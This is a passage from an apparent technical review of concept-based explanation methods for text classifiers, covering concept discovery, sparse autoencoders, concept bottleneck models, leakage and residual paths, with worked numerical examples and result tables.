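The three smallest classifiers come close to the expected rate on all four datasets. The fit is worst for Mistral and Llama, which kept their original weights and may separate the labels less sharply.

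The influence figures are also consistent with this explanation. With ten detectors for "positive" and ten for "negative", removing one leaves nine that carry the same information. On IMDB, removing a ConceptSHAP concept changes between 0.00% and 3.30% of labels. Influence on AG News is higher, up to 13.34%, but two concepts could account for most of that. Influence is averaged over concepts, so two topics with a single detector each would be enough to produce 10% if removing either detector changed every label in its topic.

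ConceptSim provides a third check on whether ConceptSHAP finds topic detectors. The average similarity between stories from the same AG News topic doesn't depend on the classifier, so topic detectors should score about the same on every classifier. ConceptSHAP scores between 0.123 and 0.132 on six classifiers. Other methods score in the same range when their rates are near 25%. HI-Concept scores 0.124 on DeBERTa, and the plain autoencoder scores 0.124 to 0.130 on BERT, DeBERTa and Pythia-1B.

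On AG News, ClassifSAE scores between 0.137 and 0.165, while random pairs of stories score about 0.06. If a topic detector scores about 0.125, detectors that only repeated the four topics would achieve between 62% and 84% of ClassifSAE's improvement over random pairs.

An average rate of 25% doesn't prove that each concept matches one topic, since a mixture of very common and very rare concepts could have the same average. Counting the predicted labels among each concept's active texts would check this. A stronger test would be to remove all the supposed "positive" concepts on IMDB at once. If they are duplicates, removing them together should affect nearly every favourable review, even though removing just one has almost no influence.

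K, the number of neighbours in the coherence term, can't be the only cause. K = 32 is higher than Yeh and colleagues' original rule allows on AG News, but it matches the rule on IMDB, where the pattern is just as clear. Hidden states near the output already form one group per label, and the diversity term permits duplicates within each group.

### Effects of the layer

All these results come from a layer near the output. Le Bail and colleagues also trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of Pythia-1B on AG News and of GPT-J on TweetEval Offensive. Recovery accuracy was generally lower in the earlier layers of both models, with a small dip in the middle of GPT-J. They explain that in the earlier layers, the last token's vector does not yet represent the meaning of the whole text.

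ConceptSim was less regular. It generally improved in the upper layers, but it rose slightly in Pythia-1B's earliest layers and peaked at some middle layers of GPT-J. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that early concepts may reflect stable patterns of vocabulary or grammar. GPT-J's middle peaks were at similar depths to its dip in recovery, so choosing a layer by readability alone could produce concepts that reproduce the classifier less well.

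Zhao and colleagues applied HI-Concept to layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT on AG News. Recovery accuracy was close to 100% at every layer. Impact was about 0.150 in the first three of these layers but 0.058 in layer 12, while four automatic measures of topic coherence improved towards the output. In the earlier layers HI-Concept used one vector per token, so a 43-word story gave g at least 430 activations instead of the ten from a single vector. That probably explains why recovery didn't decline as it did with ClassifSAE, which used only one vector.

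### Effects of the number of concepts

The number of concepts also matters, and the comparison fixed it at 20. Zhao and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts on BERT with AG News. Ten concepts recovered more labels than five, but five had the highest impact. Zhao and colleagues advise using more concepts when a dataset has more labels.

Topic coherence mostly rose with the number of concepts, even though training failed at 50 and 100 concepts, so the keywords looked more coherent for concept sets that no longer reproduced the classifier. Coherence scores are safe to compare only among runs that have passed a recovery check.

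*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a related trade-off in image classifiers. Using more concepts per class did not raise accuracy, which was already at its ceiling, but it improved results on deletion tests and made explanations of single images harder to interpret. The method uses language to fix how strongly each concept is present in each image. Letting the factorisation learn these values instead left accuracy unchanged but lowered the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. As in the text experiments, concept sets with the same recovery can differ widely in influence.

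### Later work on text

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-method comparison or published results on text for a range of thresholds or diversity weights. The closest studies address different questions. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues varied the layer, the width of the autoencoder and the way of combining tokens, and also tested replacing each activation with a yes or no. Their features reached macro F1 scores above 0.8, but this measures how well the features predict a dataset's labels, not whether they explain an existing classifier.

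Kerrigan and colleagues used a single configuration for their AG News classifier and said that the autoencoder's size and sparsity need more thorough experiments. They also suggested leaving out padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length and carry no meaning.

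## Text classifiers built with a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from the concept scores alone, but nothing in this design ensures that a score measures the concept it is named after. A score called "boredom" may measure something else, and most of the problems with these models come from such mismatches.

### From a review to three scores and a label

A concept layer uses the hidden state h to compute one score for each named concept. A label predictor, usually linear, then turns the scores into a label.

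Take the review "The cast is superb, and I was never bored" and a model with three concepts. The figures are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good acting | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| boredom | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 | 0 |
| humour | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Probability of "positive" | | | 38% | 87% |

The concept layer has responded to "bored" but not to "never". A reader who notices this can set the boredom score to 0, which changes the label to "positive". With a linear predictor, each concept's effect on the total is exactly its weight times its score. The correction changes the model's real output, not just a reconstruction.

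Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that correcting concept scores at test time raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on a set of film synopses.

Their other examples show that a concept's score can measure something quite different from what its name describes. When they replaced "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" with "AI" in a business story, the label changed to Sci/Tech and the main concept changed from "Financial terms" to "Security and identification methods", an odd description of a story about a chip company. The prediction did pass through that concept, but a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the reason for the prediction.

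### Concepts that people choose or label

The original design needs annotators to mark which concepts occur in each training text. Training then minimises a loss with two parts,

L = λ L_concepts + L_label,

where L_concepts compares the scores with the annotators' marks and L_label compares the predicted label with the true one. A large λ keeps the scores close to the marks. A small λ lets the label influence them more.

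*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a model with an unrestricted RoBERTa classifier on three datasets that have concept annotations. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, the bottleneck model was 66.9% accurate and RoBERTa 68.2%. On beer and hotel reviews, the two were within 0.2 points. A variant called SparseCBM lost 3.8 points on CEBaB. A bottleneck can therefore reduce accuracy very little, but it needs concept annotations, which are expensive. Sun and colleagues could not train either bottleneck model on their other four datasets, which include AG News and IMDB, because those had no concept labels.

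Experts can also choose the concepts and leave the scoring to a language model. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) did this for hate speech and counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech. Social scientists drew up a list of adjectives, and a language model estimated how well each one described a comment. A small classifier computed the label from these estimates, with a gate that learns the importance of each adjective and a penalty that limits how many adjectives it uses. The method averaged a macro-F1 score of 0.69 over five datasets and beat the latest published result on four of them.

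### Concepts that a language model proposes

Ludan and colleagues introduced Text Bottleneck Models in 2023. As Bhan and colleagues describe the method, GPT-4 proposes concepts in several rounds, concentrating on texts that a separately trained linear layer has mislabelled. GPT-4 also scores every new text, which makes the method expensive to run. Bhan and colleagues don't count it as a true concept bottleneck model for this reason, and Sun and colleagues object that the step from text to concepts remains a black box. One advantage is that the linear layer can't alter GPT-4's scores to make the labels easier to predict, although GPT-4's own prediction of the label may still influence them.

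*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a less resource-intensive method, CB-LLM. ChatGPT proposes the concepts, and a sentence encoder scores each text by its similarity to each concept. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a label predictor learns to predict the label from the layer's output. Bhan and colleagues trained CB-LLM's concept layer with a "cos cubed" loss, which compares the direction of the two sets of scores after raising them to the third power, so that the highest scores count most. The layer can only be as accurate as the encoder's scores, so if the encoder places "never bored" close to "boredom", the layer will learn the same mistake.

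### Concepts discovered during training

ECO-Concept, introduced by Sun and colleagues, starts without a list of concepts and learns 20 concept vectors together with the classifier. To enforce sparsity, it divides each token's attention among the concepts so that most receive none. It then adds up each concept's attention over the whole text, and a linear layer computes the label from the 20 totals.

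The first stage of training combines the ordinary label loss with two terms much like ConceptSHAP's coherence and diversity terms. The second adds a loss for comprehensibility:

1. GPT-4o reads the ten texts with the highest attention for a concept and describes what they have in common.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives only this description and highlights the matching words in 100 other texts.
3. The loss is the squared difference between the highlighting and the model's own attention, with more weight on important concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the target is zero everywhere.

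The program repeats these steps until the descriptions stop changing, which took at most three rounds. ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded RoBERTa's accuracy on all seven datasets. Both scored 93.7% on IMDB, and ECO-Concept's largest lead was 1.5 points, on CEBaB.

ECO-Concept is unusual in training directly for readability, as judged by a language model. Sun and colleagues also use language models for two of the three automatic measures that compare it with other methods, which count the concepts with a clear meaning and the distinct concepts. Training on a language model's opinion should improve such scores whether or not people agree with it. However, Sun and colleagues report that ECO-Concept also did better in studies with human participants.

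If each token's shares of attention add up to 1, as in an ordinary softmax, this also limits how meaningful the whole set can be. The 20 totals then add up to the length of the text, and words such as "the" have to count towards some concept, so the comprehensibility loss can't push all the uninformative attention to zero.

### Adding concepts until the list is complete

Bhan and colleagues wanted the shortest list of concepts that maintains the classifier's accuracy. Their method, CT-CBM, converts a fine-tuned classifier into one with a concept bottleneck. A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, first lists the topics of each text, and a clustering program then merges similar ones, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" into "supernatural entities". The method can also start from a list made another way.

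Each candidate then gets a concept vector, which is the average hidden state of texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. The candidate's score is its importance to the classifier's predictions multiplied by its identifiability, meaning how well its vector detects the concept. CT-CBM starts with enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts, chosen from groups that occur in different texts, and adds more in each round.

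The identifiability score favours common concepts over narrow ones such as "tennis", even when the classifier represents both equally clearly. Bhan and colleagues count a concept as present in any text whose product with the concept vector is above the median, so every concept is counted as present in half of the texts. They then score the result by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a concept that occurs in 10% of texts, even a perfect vector has a precision of only 20%, and F1 can't exceed 0.33. For one that occurs in 40%, the maximum F1 is 0.89.

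The training loss has the same two parts as above, with λ = 0.5. For sparsity, Bhan and colleagues add an elastic net penalty on the label predictor's weights. It combines an L1 penalty with a squared penalty, which makes weights smaller but not zero. The L1 part makes up only 1% of the mixture, so the short list of concepts probably does more than the penalty to keep explanations brief.

The table shows their results for BERT. Concept F1 measures how well the concept layer detects the annotated concepts.

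| Dataset | BERT accuracy | CB-LLM accuracy | CT-CBM accuracy | CB-LLM concepts (F1) | CT-CBM concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 41 (56.0%) | 12 (74.5%) |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 63 (56.0%) | 18 (92.9%) |
| Ledgar (contracts) | 95.6% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 78 (47.7%) | 13 (80.2%) |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 57 (29.2%) | 15 (62.3%) |
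| Movie Genre | 91.7% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 68 (29.8%) | 14 (84.5%) |

On four of the five datasets, 12 to 18 concepts were enough to stay within half a point of BERT or do better. Medical Abstracts is the exception, with a loss of six points.

The F1 comparison is somewhat unfair to CB-LLM. CB-LLM learns graded similarities, which Bhan and colleagues had to convert to yes-or-no labels. CT-CBM also keeps only a few concepts and prefers those that are easy to detect, while CB-LLM's average includes the difficult ones. Gemma-2-9B supplied the annotations, so F1 measures agreement with a language model rather than with people.

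### Leakage

A bottleneck model can achieve high accuracy with scores that carry more than their names suggest. This is leakage. Consider a concept "mentions the acting" that applies to half of all reviews, with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. Knowing whether a review mentions the acting then tells us nothing about the verdict, and a predictor that uses only this fact is right half the time. But suppose training has produced these scores:

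- 0.9 if a favourable review mentions the acting
- 0.7 if an unfavourable review mentions it
- 0.1 if a review doesn't mention it

A predictor that answers "positive" for scores above 0.8 correctly classifies every review that mentions the acting and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. A reader would take scores of both 0.9 and 0.7 to mean that the review mentions the acting. A concept detection test with a cutoff of 0.5 would also count both scores as mentions, and would give this concept a perfect F1.

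Leakage also inflates the completeness score. If the unrestricted classifier is right on 90% of reviews, the concept as named has a completeness of 0, and the leaking version has (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.625.

One of Bhan and colleagues' results looks like leakage. When CT-CBM used its own annotations for AG News, its 12 concepts had an F1 of only 52.1%, yet label accuracy was 91.1%, slightly above BERT's. Either the concepts predict the topic well even when the model often misdetects them, or the concept scores contain other information that predicts it. Training the same label predictor on the annotations instead of the scores would help separate these explanations, because a yes-or-no annotation can't carry extra information in its decimals as a score can. The gain from correcting scores on AG News is some evidence against heavy leakage, since a predictor that relied on this extra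 information should do worse when it is overwritten. But that experiment started from the version with 90.6% accuracy, which used other annotations and detected its concepts better.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy. In the example, accuracy falls back to 50%, which is all that the named concept supports. However, the model can no longer distinguish mild boredom from severe boredom. Some leakage can also survive, because the concept layer's errors can correlate with the label.

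Another remedy is to train the concept layer first and the label predictor afterwards, so that the label loss never changes the concept scores. Bhan and colleagues describe this option but trained both together. Separate training would probably help less in a converted classifier than in a new one. In a converted classifier, hidden states near the output already group by label, so the concept layer can encode the label even without the label loss.

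### A path around the concepts

A residual path is a second layer that connects h directly to the labels. The model adds this layer's output to the total from the concepts. Information missing from the named concepts can then reach the labels through this path, so training is less likely to encode it in the concept scores. Adding the path usually recovers accuracy too.

Adding a residual path removes the guarantee that the concepts fully explain the label. Suppose the residual path adds −3 to the score for the review of the superb cast. The total is then −3.5, and correcting the boredom score raises it only to −1.1. The label stays "negative" because of the residual, which no concept accounts for.

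CT-CBM uses the residual path temporarily, to test whether the model has enough concepts. After each round, Bhan and colleagues compare the model's performance with and without the path. Once the model reaches 95% of its full performance without the path, they stop adding concepts and remove it. Leakage can make the model pass this test too early, because concept scores that already encode the label leave the residual path nothing to add. A list of 12 concepts may then look complete even though the named concepts alone would not be enough to predict the labels.

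The rule also compares CT-CBM with its own residual version instead of the original classifier. On Medical Abstracts, CT-CBM scored 56.7%, which is at least 95% of the residual version's accuracy only if that version scored no more than 59.7%. If the rule was satisfied, and accuracy was similar on the texts used to check it, the residual version also fell short of BERT's 62.7%.

When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a permanent bypass by combining the adjective scores with a transformer's hidden representation, performance rose by 1.8% on average. They take this as a sign that the adjectives contain complementary information. It also suggests that the adjectives leave out some information, which the combined model can use without the reader seeing it.

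### Concepts at several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches a small network to each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. For every token, the network computes 56 concept values and multiplies each by a gate between 0 and 1. The method then averages the gated values over the tokens with learned weights, combines the layers separately for each label, and predicts the label with a linear layer. RoBERTa's hidden states pass from layer to layer unchanged, so the bottleneck restricts only the final prediction.

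The 12 layers produce 672 concept values in total, nearly as many as the 768 entries of RoBERTa's hidden state. Training uses no concept labels, so the values can carry any information that helps predict the text's class. Language models name the concepts after training.

The loss adds six terms to the ordinary label loss. Three enforce sparsity: an L1 penalty on the concept values, a penalty on spreading them over many concepts, and a penalty on open gates. The fourth penalises squared correlations between concepts, so positive and negative values can't cancel out, whereas they can in ConceptSHAP's diversity term. The fifth keeps tokens that share a dominant concept similar. The sixth discourages texts with the same label from all relying on the same few concepts, which should make it harder for a concept merely to repeat the label.

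The table gives their results on AG News. Redundancy is the average absolute correlation between concepts. The removal effect is the drop in the predicted label's probability from removing the most supportive concepts, minus the drop from removing random ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Redundancy | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, unrestricted | 94.84% | – | – |
| Adapters with the label loss only | 94.07% | 0.453 | 0.049 |
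| Gated adapters, trained with RoBERTa | 94.41% | 0.204 | 0.395 |
| Gated adapters on a frozen, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.08% | 0.178 | 0.426 |
| CB-LLM | 94.53% | 0.275 | 0.309 |
| HI-Concept | 94.69% | 0.671 | 0.830 |

The results for CB-LLM and HI-Concept are not directly comparable with the others. CB-LLM's figures come from one run, and the other methods' figures come from five. Ranjbar and colleagues also don't state which encoder or how many concepts CB-LLM and HI-Concept used. On 7,600 test stories, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the gated adapters trained with RoBERTa are not clearly better or worse than either method. HI-Concept's accuracy also has a different meaning, because it comes mostly from the classifier that HI-Concept explains.

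The effect of removing concepts depends on how widely a method spreads its activation across them. Ten concepts account for 99.8% of HI-Concept's activation but only about half of the gated adapters'. If the AG News test removed ten concepts, as the main test on another dataset did, it removed nearly all of HI-Concept's activation, so a large drop was almost certain.

Ranjbar and colleagues trained CB-LLM on 108,000 AG News stories and measured 94.5% accuracy. Bhan and colleagues trained it on 4,000 and measured 90.0%. The difference in training data probably explains much of the gap, so accuracies from different papers are weak evidence of which bottleneck is better.

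The comparison with plain adapters is more reliable because it changes only the loss. On AG News, the extra loss terms halved redundancy and made the removal effect eight times as large. On GoEmotions, a set of comments with 28 emotion labels, they also lowered redundancy, from 0.244 to 0.178. But the removal effect fell from 0.368 to 0.282, meaning that predictions depended less on the top few concepts.

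GoEmotions also had the largest drop in performance from the bottleneck. Macro-F1 was 0.523 for RoBERTa and 0.459 for the gated adapters trained with it. The drop in F1 averaged 0.124 for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples and 0.029 for the two most frequent, so the overall figure understates the drop for rare labels.

Ranjbar and colleagues had an automated auditor compare the names of 100 AG News concepts with the phrases and texts that activate those concepts. The auditor fully accepted 68. One of the rejected names was "Politics", for a concept whose main evidence included "knee", "Manning" and "Champions League". Someone who set this concept's score to zero to remove the influence of politics would remove the influence of sport instead.

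Some corrections don't depend on the concepts' names. Ranjbar and colleagues froze a trained classifier of toxic comments and learned a multiplier for each concept and label to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Swapping one group for another in a comment then changed the raw toxicity score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. The F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the model became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't.

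### New label predictors on old hidden states

CT-CBM and the frozen version of the gated adapters fall between the two families. Both keep the hidden states of an existing classifier and replace the part that computes the label. The classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained on sparse autoencoder features are similar, except that the autoencoder finds its features without labels. In all three cases, the guarantee applies to the new predictor, and the concepts explain the old classifier only as far as the two give the same labels.

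Similar accuracy doesn't establish that a concept bottleneck model makes the same predictions as the old classifier, because two models can make equally many mistakes on different texts. Recovery accuracy would show whether it does, but neither Bhan and colleagues nor Ranjbar and colleagues report it. Someone who wants to explain decisions the old classifier has already made needs that measure, though someone who plans to replace the classifier may not.
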